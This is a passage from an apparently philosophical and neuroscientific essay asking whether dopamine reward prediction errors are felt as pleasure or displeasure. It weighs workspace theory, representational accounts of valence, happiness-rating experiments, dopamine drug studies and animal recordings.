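Steady supplies and hours of anaesthesia last too long to resemble reward errors. Brief bursts of arousal, which researchers have begun to study, would be more like dopamine bursts. *Shared subcortical arousal systems across sensory modalities during transient modulation of attention* argues that earlier work on rapid changes of attention focused too much on the cortex and on one sense at a time. It considers whether the senses share a set of arousal circuits, with the midbrain reticular formation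 and the central thalamus among the main candidates. Baars's original proposal included both structures, but here their role is to change attention, and the content still comes from the senses.

Munn, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *The ascending arousal system shapes neural dynamics*, used fMRI scans of people without a set task to look for brief bursts of activity in the locus coeruleus, the main source of noradrenaline, and the basal forebrain, an important source of acetylcholine. These bursts were precisely timed relative to changes in activity across the whole brain. They describe these changes as movements over a landscape, where moving between some patterns of activity takes little energy and moving between others takes a lot. They hypothesize that noradrenaline and acetylcholine reshape this landscape by changing how strongly neurons respond to their inputs.

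They also found that in experienced meditators, changes linked to the locus coeruleus accompanied internal shifts in conscious awareness. This is the best evidence here that a neuromodulator does more than keep the brain awake, because it connects bursts of activity to particular moments of experience. But the evidence is correlational, so the burst might cause the shift, or something in the cortex might cause both.

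If the burst does cause the shift, noradrenaline would help determine *when* one content gives way to another, much as the reward signal does in the 1998 model. The new content would still have to come from somewhere else, and the same kind of burst could take the meditator from a worry to her breathing or the reverse. A person can wake up, detect a faint pattern or shift attention without feeling any better or worse. To show that the chemical signal contributes to felt valence, researchers would therefore need to keep wakefulness and the content of experience constant, change the error, and find that the experience became more or less pleasant.

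## How could an error signal become a content that is broadcast?

On workspace theory, the student can feel her +6 as pleasant only if something like "this is better than I expected" enters her workspace. A burst of dopamine isn't yet such a thought, but it may already represent something to the parts of her brain that learn from it. If so, that content might only need to enter the workspace, without another system having to create a new one.

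### When a signal represents something

Many things affect learning without representing anything. A neuron's temperature, for example, may change how quickly a synapse strengthens, but it would be odd to call the temperature correct or incorrect, which a representation can be. But we could reasonably call a dopamine burst a mistake if a drug set it off while the student was looking at a blank page, because her brain might then raise its estimate of the page's value even though nothing good had happened.

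Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, explain representation in terms of a sender, a signal and a receiver. The receiver has its job because doing that job worked in the past. Its success depends on some fact that it can't detect directly, so it responds to the signal instead. If it does better this way because the signal tends to match the fact, then the signal represents the fact. In the student's case, the dopamine neurons are the sender, and the receiver is whatever stores her brain's estimates of value. Those estimates improve because the burst usually matches the gap between the estimate and the reward.

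By this standard, an error signal can represent something without entering the workspace. It might go only to the mechanism that adjusts the estimates, which uses it only to make those adjustments.

### Errors about estimates

More surprisingly, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2012) claims in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* that the error signal represents a fact about another representation. A 2014 blog commentary with the same title explains the idea with a price tag. Someone who says the tag came from a dot-matrix printer is describing the tag, while someone who says the price is lower than last week is describing what the tag represents. Shea counts a signal as a metarepresentation if its correctness depends on the content of another representation.

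The student's +6 seems to pass this test, because it is correct only if her brain's estimate was 6 below the reward. Shea thinks it also works as an instruction to raise the estimate in proportion.

A critic could reply that the error is about the world, so that a positive error means "better than usual". The two readings differ when the estimate is wrong. Suppose the cakes at a café have been worth 6 on average, the student's brain estimates them at 4, and today's cake is worth 5. The error is 5 − 4 = +1. The signal is false on the critic's reading, because today's cake was worse than usual, but true on Shea's, because the estimate was lower than the reward. Raising the estimate toward 6 is also the right thing to do. Shea's reading therefore makes better sense of the signal in the cases where the learner most needs correcting.

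A harder objection to answer is that the arithmetic explains everything by itself. An engineer can describe how a program subtracts one number from another and adjusts the first, without mentioning what the result represents. Pain and Mann's approach suggests that this description leaves out why the adjustment helps. But the same answer would apply to very simple devices. A thermostat that learned when a room usually gets cold would compare each temperature with its own estimate, and its errors would pass Shea's test too. Shea can accept that such a simple device passes, because the kind of representation he has in mind doesn't require any concepts.

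The content of the dopamine signal may also be vaguer than Shea's account suggests. Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman argue that dopamine signals errors in sensory predictions, as when the rats got vanilla milk instead of chocolate, as well as errors in reward predictions. If the same cells signal both kinds of error, a burst might represent only that some prediction was wrong. Shea could broaden his account to allow for this, but that content is even further from "my grade is better than I expected".

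Being a metarepresentation probably doesn't bring an error signal closer to being conscious. Some philosophers hold that a mental state is conscious when the brain represents it with a further state, but their theories usually require the person to represent herself as being in the first state. An error represents only that an estimate is wrong and by how much. Shea's own examples give another reason for doubt. Carruthers (2023) reports in *On Valence* that Shea makes a similar argument about the errors that guide movement. When the student reaches for her phone, her brain corrects the path of her hand as it moves, and she usually feels none of the corrections. So if Shea is right, the brain produces many metarepresentations that people don't feel.

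### Value attached to an object

Carruthers, who is also a philosopher, starts from value instead of error. He thinks valence represents how good or bad something is for the organism, by standards the brain has acquired through evolution and learning. This representation comes in degrees and doesn't need words or concepts, much as someone can see that one crowd is bigger than another without counting.

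The brain also binds valence to whatever it is evaluating. When the student imagines an evening at the cinema, her brain gives it some positive value and attaches that value to the image. She can then compare the cinema with staying in. Carruthers thinks most intuitive decisions work like this.

In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers says that valence doesn't have to be conscious. When someone eats sugar or fat, for example, signals from the gut reach structures below the cortex. He calls these unconscious pleasures, though they have no *felt* valence in the sense used here. In his other example, someone who is proofreading reads the word "island", which stirs up memories of a Caribbean holiday. She isn't conscious of them at first, but her brain evaluates them as good, their value attracts attention, and suddenly she is thinking about tropical fish.

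If we combine this with workspace theory, valence becomes felt when the brain broadcasts it together with its object. The student experiences the 85 *as good*, rather than experiencing an 85 and a separate sensation of +6. Her memory, planning and speech can all use that evaluation.

This is a plausible account of how pleasure could enter the workspace, but it gives the dopamine error a smaller role than we might expect. In Carruthers's account of learning, someone about to eat an apple expects it to be pleasant to some degree. If it is more pleasant than she expected, her brain uses the difference to raise the stored value of apples. The pleasantness comes first, and the brain calculates the error from it. If dopamine carries that error, it changes how much she will look forward to the next apple, but it doesn't make this one pleasant.

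In the exam study, however, feelings followed the gap between the grade and the prediction. Carruthers could explain this with his claim that signs of progress towards a goal produce positive valence and obstacles produce negative valence. An 85 could count as progress for a student who expected 70 and as a setback for one who expected 95. Expectations would then affect how each student's brain evaluates the grade, without either student feeling a dopamine error.

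He also cites evidence that people enjoy a wine more if they expect it to taste good. If they simply felt the error, a higher expectation should make the same wine more disappointing. But the expectation might also improve the taste. If it raises a drinker's prediction from 4 to 6 and her reward from 5 to 8, the error rises from 1 to 2. So the wine result is some evidence against the idea that people feel errors, but it doesn't refute it.

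Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, disagrees with Carruthers about what valence is, arguing that an experience is pleasant because it commands the person to get more of it, and unpleasant because it commands her to get less. Carruthers replies that people can't help looking at a gruesome accident, even though a command to have less of the experience should make them look away. That isn't decisive, since people often disobey commands and curiosity could outweigh this one. His other reply, that valence signals appear in different brain areas from those that plan and start actions, seems stronger.

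Barlassina's view doesn't help the argument for felt errors much, though. Shea also finds an instruction in the dopamine error, but it is an instruction to the learning system to revise an estimate, such as "raise the value of apples", whereas Barlassina's is "more of this experience". Anyone combining the two views has to explain how the first instruction becomes the second.

### Success, failure and attention

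In *Consciousness, attention, and the motivation-affect system*, Cochrane tries to explain what triggers the workspace broadcast. He thinks a person's motives, such as hunger, fear, curiosity and long-term goals, always compete for control of what she does and thinks about. Each motive creates a demand for information useful to it. If the student is hungry, for example, the demand is for sights and thoughts of food.

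When several motives compete for the same resources, pleasure and displeasure settle the competition. Cochrane thinks the feeling of pleasure represents success in getting something good, and the feeling of displeasure represents failure to get rid of something bad. As evidence, he points to people with pain asymbolia, who can detect damage to their bodies, and sometimes even pull away, without finding it unpleasant. He infers that for damage to feel unpleasant, the brain must detect it and also represent its own failure to deal with it.

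Cochrane predicts that the intensity of a pleasure is proportional to the level of the good multiplied by the strength of the person's response to it. If the good is 10 and the response is 0.5, the intensity is proportional to 5. If either is zero, there is no pleasure. A reward prediction error instead subtracts the expected reward from the actual one, so when someone who loves coffee gets her usual cup, the error is zero. Cochrane's formula still allows her to enjoy it, which is surely right. But the formula doesn't include surprise, so he needs something else to explain why an unexpected 85 feels better than an expected one. Perhaps the person responds more strongly to the unexpected one.

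The most urgent success or failure then directs what Cochrane calls alerting attention, which keeps the brain sensitive to incoming information that matters to its goals. The motive and the information strengthen each other until they overwhelm their competitors, which triggers the broadcast. The student's wish to pass the course makes her brain more sensitive to the grade, the grade strengthens the wish, and both become conscious together. A soldier in battle may not feel a serious wound for several minutes because, according to Cochrane, fear or anger is winning the competition.

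His evidence includes experiments on binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the person's experience alternates between them. Fearful faces tend to dominate neutral pictures, and so do spiders in people with a spider phobia. Letters and numbers can also dominate if researchers have recently linked them to money. These results suggest that motives affect which content becomes conscious, although a person can be conscious of a letter that wins her money without enjoying it.

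Cochrane also discusses akinetic mutism, in which patients with damage to frontal areas of the brain are awake but hardly speak or act. One woman who recovered after months said that during that time she had never felt afraid or anxious, or wanted to communicate. He takes this as evidence that consciousness might depend on affective states. But the damage could have removed her motives and her experiences separately, or stopped her from storing memories of what she experienced.

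Cochrane acknowledges that his theory is hard to test. He counts the wish to know what is going on as a motive, so nearly anything a person notices can be relevant to something she wants. He suggests looking at what people report spontaneously, since asking them about an object makes it relevant. If they often mentioned things that were neither new nor important to them, that would count against his theory.

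### Three ways in for a dopamine pulse

None of these accounts places the dopamine error itself in the workspace, but each allows that a pulse of dopamine could help something else enter it, whether through the evaluation circuits, through the body, or by attracting attention.

The dopamine burst might change how the evaluation circuits respond to the grade. Carruthers reports that positive valence depends especially on connections between the ventral striatum, which receives dopamine, and the orbitofrontal cortex. If the burst made this network assign a higher value to the 85, and the brain then broadcast the grade with its value, the student would feel good about her grade. For simple rewards, the burst could come early enough, since it can begin before brain activity starts to differ between seen and unseen stimuli.

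This route has two gaps. First, the circuits might already be able to evaluate an 85 from the number and the student's goals, in which case the dopamine only trains them for the next exam. Second, after a bad surprise, some mechanism would have to convert the pause in dopamine into activity in the network that handles negative valence. Carruthers thinks largely separate networks handle positive and negative valence, with the amygdala, the insula and other parts of the orbitofrontal cortex handling the negative side. He therefore doubts that the two form a single scale with zero in the middle, but the reward prediction error is such a scale.

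Alternatively, the student might feel her heart beat faster, her breathing quicken and her palms sweat, and these sensations might enter the workspace. Many such bodily changes begin before a person is conscious of their cause, so they are early enough to shape the experience. Araya (2018), in *Against the “non-sensory” view of affective valence*, criticises Carruthers for treating valence as an inner signal that is neither perceptual nor conceptual. Someone who shares that doubt may find the body a more natural place to look for pleasure.

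On this route, the student would feel her heart pounding, which happens in joy, rage and terror alike. Carruthers points out that jumping out of an aeroplane can be terrifying or exhilarating, depending on whether the person believes her parachute works. Her body might react similarly in both cases, so the pleasantness seems to need an evaluation too. It is also unclear whether dopamine starts the bodily changes. In Carruthers's account, the brain's first evaluation of an event triggers them directly. That evaluation could cause both the dopamine burst and the pounding heart, so the student could feel her heart pounding without any contribution from dopamine.

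Finally, the pulse might direct attention to whatever caused it. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors*, a review, reports that positive errors could increase attention to cues related to the reward. The 85 would then stand out on the screen and stay in the student's mind while other things fade. That would make the grade more likely to be broadcast in the workspace, but it wouldn't make the grade pleasant, since unpleasant things such as a gruesome accident hold attention just as well.

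*Impact of Emotion on Consciousness* (Rømer Thomsen, Lou and colleagues, 2011) gives this route some indirect support. The researchers showed 30 people faces very briefly, with a meaningless picture before and after each one, then asked them which face it was and how confident they were that they had seen one. When the faces appeared for 32 milliseconds, people identified 72.8 per cent of the happy ones and 66 per cent of the sad ones. At 80 milliseconds, they identified 82.5 per cent of the happy faces, 78.7 per cent of the sad and 77.2 per cent of the neutral. They were also slightly more confident about happy faces. In a version with words, people did better with positive words than with neutral ones.

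When 15 of the same people saw faces for only 16 milliseconds, they were guessing, and the emotion on the face made no difference to their accuracy. This could mean that positive value helps a content only when the content is already strong enough that it might become conscious. But differences in accuracy are hard to find when everyone is guessing, so the faces may have had effects that the test missed.

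Rømer Thomsen and colleagues also recorded from electrodes in a chronic pain patient's anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of the frontal lobe. The signals for happy and sad faces differed only when he could see the faces, and then for about 30 milliseconds, starting roughly half a second after the face appeared. That is late enough that the difference could reflect processing that happened after he saw the face. They suggest that dopamine may explain the advantage of positive stimuli, but they didn't measure it, and a happy face isn't necessarily a better-than-expected one.

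### Can someone tell that her dopamine has risen?

All three routes allow the student to feel the effects of a pulse without access to the pulse itself. If she had direct access, she should be able to notice a rise in dopamine, remember it, report it and act on it in new ways, even if nothing else about her situation had changed.

A drug experiment that Cochrane describes suggests that this access may be poor. People addicted to cocaine, which slows the removal of dopamine from the space between cells, were given one drip of cocaine and another of saline. At very low doses they reported no difference between the drips, yet they tended to prefer the cocaine. Cochrane accepts that this may be an unconscious pleasure, and says it was too mild to win priority over whatever else was going on. The result fits his theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the drug strengthened a habit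 of choosing one drip without producing any pleasure. Cocaine also affects noradrenaline and serotonin, and it acts for much longer than a natural dopamine burst.

An animal could learn to raise its own dopamine for a reward without noticing the dopamine. Suppose a mouse gets a drop of water whenever a sensor detects enough dopamine in its brain, and it learns to trigger the sensor more often. This would show that the mouse can influence its dopamine, but the water could be reinforcing whatever the mouse was doing or anticipating just beforehand. Similarly, people who learn to control a single motor unit with the help of clicks don't need to feel the motor unit.

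In a more demanding test, researchers would produce dopamine pulses at random moments and reward the mouse for pressing one lever after a pulse and another when there had been none. They would also have to check that the mouse wasn't relying on a twitch or a faster heartbeat. If the mouse could then use the same information for a new task without being retrained, that would be much better evidence of the flexible use that workspace theory requires.

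Rats that press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons raise a similar problem. The rat may press because it expects something it wants, or the dopamine may strengthen the habit with each press, as in a three-factor rule, without the rat expecting anything. To separate these possibilities, one could teach the rat that a tone predicts stimulation, then let it choose between a lever that has produced stimulation and one that has produced food. If the rat expects stimulation as a specific outcome, the tone should make it favour the first lever. However, a rat could come to seek a burst much faster than any natural one even if an ordinary error signal only teaches it. A rat could also represent stimulation as an outcome worth working for without the stimulation feeling pleasant.

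People can describe what they are experiencing, so a researcher could test whether a volunteer can sense activity in her own midbrain. In a brain scanner, she could watch a meter that tracks this activity and try to push it up, perhaps by imagining praise or a win. If she succeeds, she may have learned which thoughts work, and she has access to those thoughts whether or not she has access to her dopamine. Comparing her with volunteers who see a false meter would show whether the real feedback helped her learn, but not whether she could sense the activity. To test that, the researcher would have to hide the meter, ask her to keep the same image in mind, and see whether she could still tell when the activity went up. Even then, the scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, so a rise in the signal needn't be a rise in dopamine.

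## Do reported feelings follow dopamine error signals?

A volunteer's feelings could follow her dopamine even if she can't sense it. Researchers can test this by having her play a game that produces reward prediction errors of known size and repeatedly asking her how she feels. They can also give her a drug that changes her dopamine or, much more rarely, measure it through an electrode in her brain.

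### Happiness in a gambling game

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) scanned 26 people while they made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After choosing a gamble, participants waited six seconds to see the result. Every two or three choices, they moved a slider to answer the question "How happy are you at this moment?"

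By the end they had £28.51 on average, up from the £20 they started with, but they were no happier. Their average rating was 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yet the ratings moved a lot along the way, typically by about 17 points from one to the next. Rutledge and colleagues explained these movements with the equation

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

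Each sum (Σ) runs over all the trials j up to the current one, t. CR is the certain reward, if the person took it. EV is the expected value of a gamble she chose, meaning the average of its two outcomes, and RPE is the reward prediction error, the actual outcome minus that average. The baseline is w₀, and the other weights determine how much each kind of event matters. The forgetting factor, γ, is between 0 and 1 and makes older events count for less. (It isn't the γ in the formula for the error itself, which reduces the value of rewards still to come.)

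Suppose the student plays three trials with these invented numbers: a baseline of 50, weights of 4, 3 and 6 per pound, and a forgetting factor of 0.6. Each new total is the old one multiplied by 0.6, plus the latest trial's value.

| Trial | What happens | This trial adds | New total | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She gambles on £2 or nothing (EV = £1) and wins. The error is +£1. | 3 × 1 + 6 × 1 = 9 | 9 | 59 |
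| 2 | She takes a certain 50p. There is no error. | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 0.6 × 9 + 2 = 7.4 | 57.4 |
| 3 | She gambles on £3 or nothing (EV = £1.50) and gets nothing. The error is −£1.50. | 3 × 1.5 − 6 × 1.5 = −4.5 | 0.6 × 7.4 − 4.5 = −0.06 | 49.94 |

She is now £2.50 richer, but her happiness is back at its baseline.

With the weights fitted to each person, the equation accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so a win five trials earlier had 8 per cent of the effect of a win on the latest trial.

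Rutledge and colleagues tested whether participants were reporting a feeling or only how well they thought they were doing. They kept the current earnings on the screen in a new experiment with 22 people, half of whom had also taken part in the first. If the ratings were estimates of success, they should have followed the earnings closely, but recent expectations and errors still explained them. The same pattern appeared in 18,420 people who played a shorter version on their phones for no money. It appeared even in players' first ratings, before they had much chance to work out what the researchers were looking for.

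In another experiment, the game hid the results of half the gambles people chose. Choosing a gamble with a positive expected value made people happier even when they never found out whether they had won. This seems to conflict with the preprint mentioned at the start, in which expectations had a negligible effect on feeling. But the conflict may partly be over what counts as an error. Under the standard formula, good news about the future produces a positive error before any reward arrives, so a promising gamble can produce one when it appears on the screen. Rutledge and colleagues count this as an effect of expectation.

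*Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (Vanhasbroeck et al., 2021), a preregistered replication of the behavioural experiment, mostly confirmed the results.

### The striatum and the insula

The brain scans partly support the argument for felt errors, but they also raise a problem for it. When people saw their options and outcomes, activity in the ventral striatum, which receives a lot of dopamine, predicted how happy they would later say they were. The same activity rose and fell with the certain rewards, expected values and errors in the equation.

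But when the happiness question appeared, people's answers were related to activity in the right anterior insula, not the ventral striatum. This part of the cortex helps sense the state of the body, and Rutledge and colleagues also connect it with awareness of emotion. A simple explanation is that the striatum processes the event and other areas support the feeling that follows. The insula might instead help people judge how they feel in order to answer, which isn't quite the same as having the feeling.

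Rutledge and colleagues also tested whether striatal activity could statistically account for the link between the errors and happiness, and found no significant evidence that it did. They suggest this might be because the odds in their game were always even, so people could learn nothing useful from the errors. They predicted that striatal activity would account for the link in people who were learning from the errors.

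### Which error do feelings follow?

Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people play a game in which they repeatedly chose between two cars and had to learn which was more likely to win. The points at stake varied independently of the chance of winning, so participants could not use them to predict the winner.

Suppose the student thinks her car has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A win with 20 points at stake gives her 10 more than the average she expected, and a win with 80 at stake gives her 40 more. The reward prediction error is four times as large for the second win, but she learns the same thing about the car from both, because her error about the probability is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each time.

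Happiness followed the error about probability, not the reward prediction error, even though people took the points into account when choosing. This is a problem for the argument that people feel dopamine's error, because on the standard account dopamine signals errors about how much reward arrives. A defender could reply that dopamine signals errors about whatever the brain is learning. That is plausible, since researchers have proposed several kinds of dopamine error, but it would need evidence that dopamine also followed the error about probability in this game.

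Feelings can also influence error signals. In an experiment by Eldar and Niv that Kishida and Sands review, people played slot machines before and after a wheel of fortune gave them a large win or loss. The wheel changed their mood, which then changed how they responded to the small wins that followed. So a happy person's large response to a win may be partly due to her happiness.

### Raising and blocking dopamine

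Drug studies provide better evidence of causation. In *Dopaminergic Modulation of Decision Making and Subjective Well-Being* (2015), Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues used levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. According to the Society for Neuroscience's *High Levels of Dopamine May Lead to Increased Risk-Taking* (2015), 30 healthy adults played a gambling game once on levodopa and once on a placebo. On levodopa, they took more gambles when they could win money, but not when they could only lose it. They were also happier after small wins than they were on the placebo, and as happy as they were after large ones. On the placebo, large wins made them happier than small ones.

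The researchers speculated that levodopa might make the brain release similar amounts of dopamine for every reward. If so, happiness followed the dopamine and not the size of the reward, as people who think these error signals are felt would predict. But the researchers didn't measure dopamine release, and the drug might have worked in another way, for example by making evaluation circuits respond more strongly to any win.

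Levodopa doesn't seem to make people happier in general. Liggins, Pihl and colleagues (2012), in *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood*, gave healthy volunteers two different doses and found that neither changed their positive mood. The two results are compatible if dopamine affects how strongly people react to events (the weights in the happiness equation) but not their baseline happiness. Rutledge and colleagues suggested something similar in 2014.

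Levodopa may also change what people expect. *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans* reports that the drug increased the pleasure people expected from future events they had imagined while on it. This effect alone wouldn't explain why small wins felt better. If the student had valued the first gamble in the table at £1.50 instead of £1, she would have been happier while waiting, but winning £2 would have been a smaller surprise. The trial would then have added 3 × 1.5 + 6 × 0.5 = 7.5 to her happiness instead of 9.

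If the same dopamine error both taught people and felt good, a drug that changed the feeling should change the learning to match. *Evidence for dopaminergic involvement in endogenous modulation of pain relief* describes a game in which one option gave a 75 per cent chance of relief from pain and the other 25 per cent. People chose the better option less often on levodopa, and also on naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors. These changes didn't match the drugs' effects on how much relief people reported. Some people noticed the odds and others didn't, so the game involved more than one way of making decisions. The mismatch therefore doesn't rule out a shared error signal, but it makes a simple version of that idea less likely.

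### Dopamine and music

The strongest drug evidence that dopamine affects pleasure itself comes from music. In the double-blind study *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) gave 27 healthy people levodopa, a placebo and risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors, one in each of three sessions. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased pleasure from the music and risperidone reduced it.

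In the University of Barcelona's *Dopamine modulates reward experiences elicited by music*, participants listened to their own favourite songs and to ten pop songs by artists such as Katy Perry and One Direction. They rated their pleasure as they listened, and again for each song as a whole. They also said how much of their own money they would pay for each song, and were willing to pay more on levodopa than on risperidone. Risperidone reduced the chills that some people get at the best moments of a song. Sweating, which increases with emotional arousal, changed in the same directions as the pleasure ratings.

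The experiment has an advantage over many others because it both raised and lowered dopamine, with opposite effects. But risperidone also blocks serotonin receptors, so dopamine may not explain all of the drug's effects. Ferreri told PsyPost in *Listening to the music you love will make your brain release more* (2019) that the team couldn't conclude that taking dopamine will increase anyone's musical pleasure. Her results seem to conflict with *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a review which concludes that raising people's dopamine doesn't reliably increase their ratings of pleasure, though it can make them want things more.

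Applying these results to error signals raises a further problem, because people enjoy music they already know well. Someone who plays her favourite song for the hundredth time knows what is coming and how much she will enjoy it, so the reward prediction error should be close to zero, yet she still enjoys it. She may partly enjoy being right about what comes next. Trapp, Guitart-Masip and Schröger (2022), in *A link between age, affect, and predictions?*, review experiments in which people preferred pictures that helped them make predictions, and one in which predictable melodies produced larger pupils, a sign of arousal. They distinguish errors of perception, such as a wrong guess about the next note, from reward prediction errors. Only the latter indicate whether an outcome was better or worse than expected. So dopamine might contribute to musical pleasure without any reward prediction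 error being felt.

### Measuring dopamine in people

None of these studies measured the brief dopamine signal directly. A pill works for hours, and Kishida and Sands point out that brain scans track oxygen use, which can't by itself show that dopamine caused the activity.

During brain surgery, researchers can record directly from regions that contain dopamine neurons. *A computational approach to "free will" constrained by the games we play* describes recordings that Zaghloul and colleagues made in the substantia nigra of people with Parkinson's disease, who played a gambling game while surgeons implanted electrodes for their treatment. Kishida and Sands count these recordings as support for reward prediction errors in human dopamine neurons. However, Parkinson's disease kills many of the dopamine neurons in this region, so the surviving ones may not behave like a healthy person's.

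In a 2016 study, Kishida and colleagues measured dopamine release in the human striatum several times a second while participants played a stock market game. On each trial, participants chose what percentage of their money to bet and then saw the price go up or down, so they could always see what they would have won or lost with a bigger bet. When they bet nearly everything, dopamine rose after good surprises and fell after bad ones, as the standard theory predicts. When they bet less, this response shrank, and with small enough bets it reversed.

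Suppose the student has 100 points and expects no change in the price, which then rises by 10 per cent. If she bet 90 points, she gains 9 and misses out on 1. If she bet only 20, she gains 2 and misses out on 8. A signal that subtracted the missed gain from the actual one would be +8 after the large bet and −6 after the small one, even though she gained points both times. If the price fell by 10 per cent instead, she would lose 2 points with the small bet and avoid losing another 8, and the signal would be +6.

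This looks a lot like regret and relief. Kishida and colleagues, quoted in *An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring*, call the signal "consistent with how one should 'feel'". The word "should" matters because nobody asked the participants how they felt. The paper that quotes them offers a more mundane explanation, that the part of the signal about missed outcomes comes from a second system, which works roughly in opposition to dopamine's reward errors and is suited to predicting unpleasant events.

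The happiness ratings don't clearly support the comparison with regret, either. In 2014, Rutledge and colleagues tried adding the options that people had turned down to their equation, but the simpler version did better. So missed outcomes had a large effect on dopamine in one game and no clear effect on happiness in the other. However, players in the stock market game see what they missed on every trial, while people who turn down a gamble never find out whether they would have won. To settle this, researchers would need to ask people how they feel during the stock market game while measuring their dopamine.

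### From a pulse to a mood

Even if the ratings matched the errors perfectly, they would outlast the dopamine bursts, as the students' moods did in the exam study. A trial with a gamble takes at least seven seconds, so a win from two trials ago still affects the student's rating long after its burst has ended. Her brain must keep a running total, as in the fourth column of the table, and the burst is at most one of the things that change it.

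On this view, the error is an input to the feeling, as a deposit is to a bank balance. Someone can check her balance without seeing each deposit, and the student could likewise feel the total without feeling any single error.

A defender could say that each burst also produces a brief pleasure that fades before the slider appears. The ratings can't rule this out, because people give them several seconds later and are rating their overall happiness, not the last outcome. Alternatively, the running total might be a slow change in the level of dopamine. But then levodopa should improve mood even when nothing good is happening, and it didn't in the experiment by Liggins and colleagues.

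The happiness equation doesn't explain how the total becomes a feeling, since a spreadsheet can calculate the same total. Kishida and Sands acknowledge that researchers have done little to explain how events change the brain networks behind emotion and the experiences that go with them. The equation predicts how people will rate their happiness on the slider, and it would do so equally well whether the errors affected their feelings through a broadcast thought, such as "I'm doing better than I expected", or through a chemical effect that they can't put into words.

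### The size of a loss

People also report feeling worse after losses, and dopamine explains these reports least well because a pause in firing is a poor measure of how much someone has lost. Suppose a cell in the striatum responds to 100 dopamine neurons that each fire four times a second. In 200 milliseconds, they normally produce about 80 spikes in total. If they triple their rate after a good surprise, they produce 240, and a smaller good surprise can produce any number in between. After a bad surprise they can fall to zero, but once they are silent, the cell receives the same signal whether someone has lost £1 or £50.

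A pause in dopamine firing could carry more information about the size of a loss in two ways. The pause could last longer after a bigger loss. Or neurons could predict different amounts of reward, as in the theory of distributional coding, so that a small shortfall silences only those with high predictions, though a large enough loss would still silence them all.

Recordings from animals suggest that the negative error signal is real but harder to find than the positive one. In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, 13 of 44 dopamine neurons in rats fired significantly more after an unexpected reward, and only 7 fired significantly less when an expected reward didn't come. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* found dips in dopamine in every part of the striatum it examined, including one where an earlier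 study had found none. These dips followed missing rewards, not painful or frightening events. Schultz (2019), in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, reports that some dopamine neurons do respond to unpleasant stimuli but don't seem to signal how bad things are in general or how much worse they are than expected.

In the exam study, a grade below expectations lowered positive feeling more than twice as much as a grade equally far above expectations raised it. If students felt their dopamine errors directly, we would expect good surprises to have the larger effect, because dopamine neurons can speed up much more than they can slow down. A later process could amplify the pause in dopamine firing, but then that process would determine how bad the student feels.

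Displeasure could instead depend on another signal. Kishida and Sands describe a follow-up by Moran and colleagues, who measured serotonin in the human striatum during the same stock market game and found that it changed in the opposite direction to dopamine. If serotonin rises further as losses get bigger, it could carry the information that a pause leaves out. These participants didn't rate their feelings either, so the link between serotonin and displeasure is as hypothetical as the link between dopamine and pleasure. A second signal would also be a problem for the view that people feel these signals directly. The student puts her happiness at a single point on a slider, so her brain would have to combine the two signals somewhere, and the result would be a better candidate for what she feels than either signal alone.

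## Can the chemical signal and the feeling come apart?

If people feel dopamine's error signal itself, they should have the feeling whenever the brain broadcasts the signal. A single clear case of the signal without the feeling would therefore refute the argument. Someone enjoying a meal while her dopamine stays level would be weaker evidence against it, because that would show only that pleasure has other sources, which a defender of the argument can accept.

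Clear cases of the signal without the feeling are hard to find because researchers would have to show that a person or an animal feels nothing. Instead, they study subjects who probably lack one particular kind of experience, such as anaesthetised rats, monkeys with damaged visual cortex, sleeping cats, and people shown symbols too briefly to see them. How much each case shows depends on which experience is missing.

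### Pinches and flashes under anaesthesia

An unexpected pinch is a bad surprise, so on the standard theory it should make dopamine neurons fire less. But for years, recordings showed that some of the cells researchers took to be dopamine neurons fired more in response to unpleasant stimuli, from 3 to 49 per cent of them depending on the study.

In *Uniform Inhibition of Dopamine Neurons in the Ventral Tegmental Area* (2004), Ungless, Magill and Bolam suggested that the cells excited by unpleasant stimuli were not dopamine neurons, since researchers had usually identified them only by their electrical behaviour. They recorded from single cells in anaesthetised rats while pinching a foot, then tested the same cells for an enzyme that neurons need to make dopamine. The pinch inhibited 10 of the 12 cells that had the enzyme and excited four of the six that lacked it. The dopamine neurons also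 fired fewer bursts during the pinch and returned to their normal rate as soon as it ended.

The word "uniform" in the title turned out to be too strong. *Phasic excitation of dopamine neurons in ventral VTA by noxious stimuli* (2009), which Ungless co-wrote, found that such stimuli excite some dopamine neurons in the lower part of the same region, again in anaesthetised rats. Kishida and Sands suggest that an animal with no experience of shocks or pinches may take them as new information instead of as something bad. That could explain some bursts of dopamine activity in awake animals, but it is less convincing for a rat under anaesthetic.

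Light can also affect dopamine neurons during anaesthesia. In *How visual stimuli activate dopaminergic neurons at short latency* (Dommett, Coizet and colleagues, 2005), the dopamine neurons of anaesthetised rats responded to visual stimuli only after the researchers released the superior colliculus from inhibition. This midbrain structure receives signals directly from the eyes and is especially sensitive to sudden changes in brightness. Releasing the visual cortex from inhibition didn't make the neurons responsive. The experiment therefore shows that visual signals can reach dopamine neurons through the colliculus under anaesthesia, but not that they do so without this intervention.

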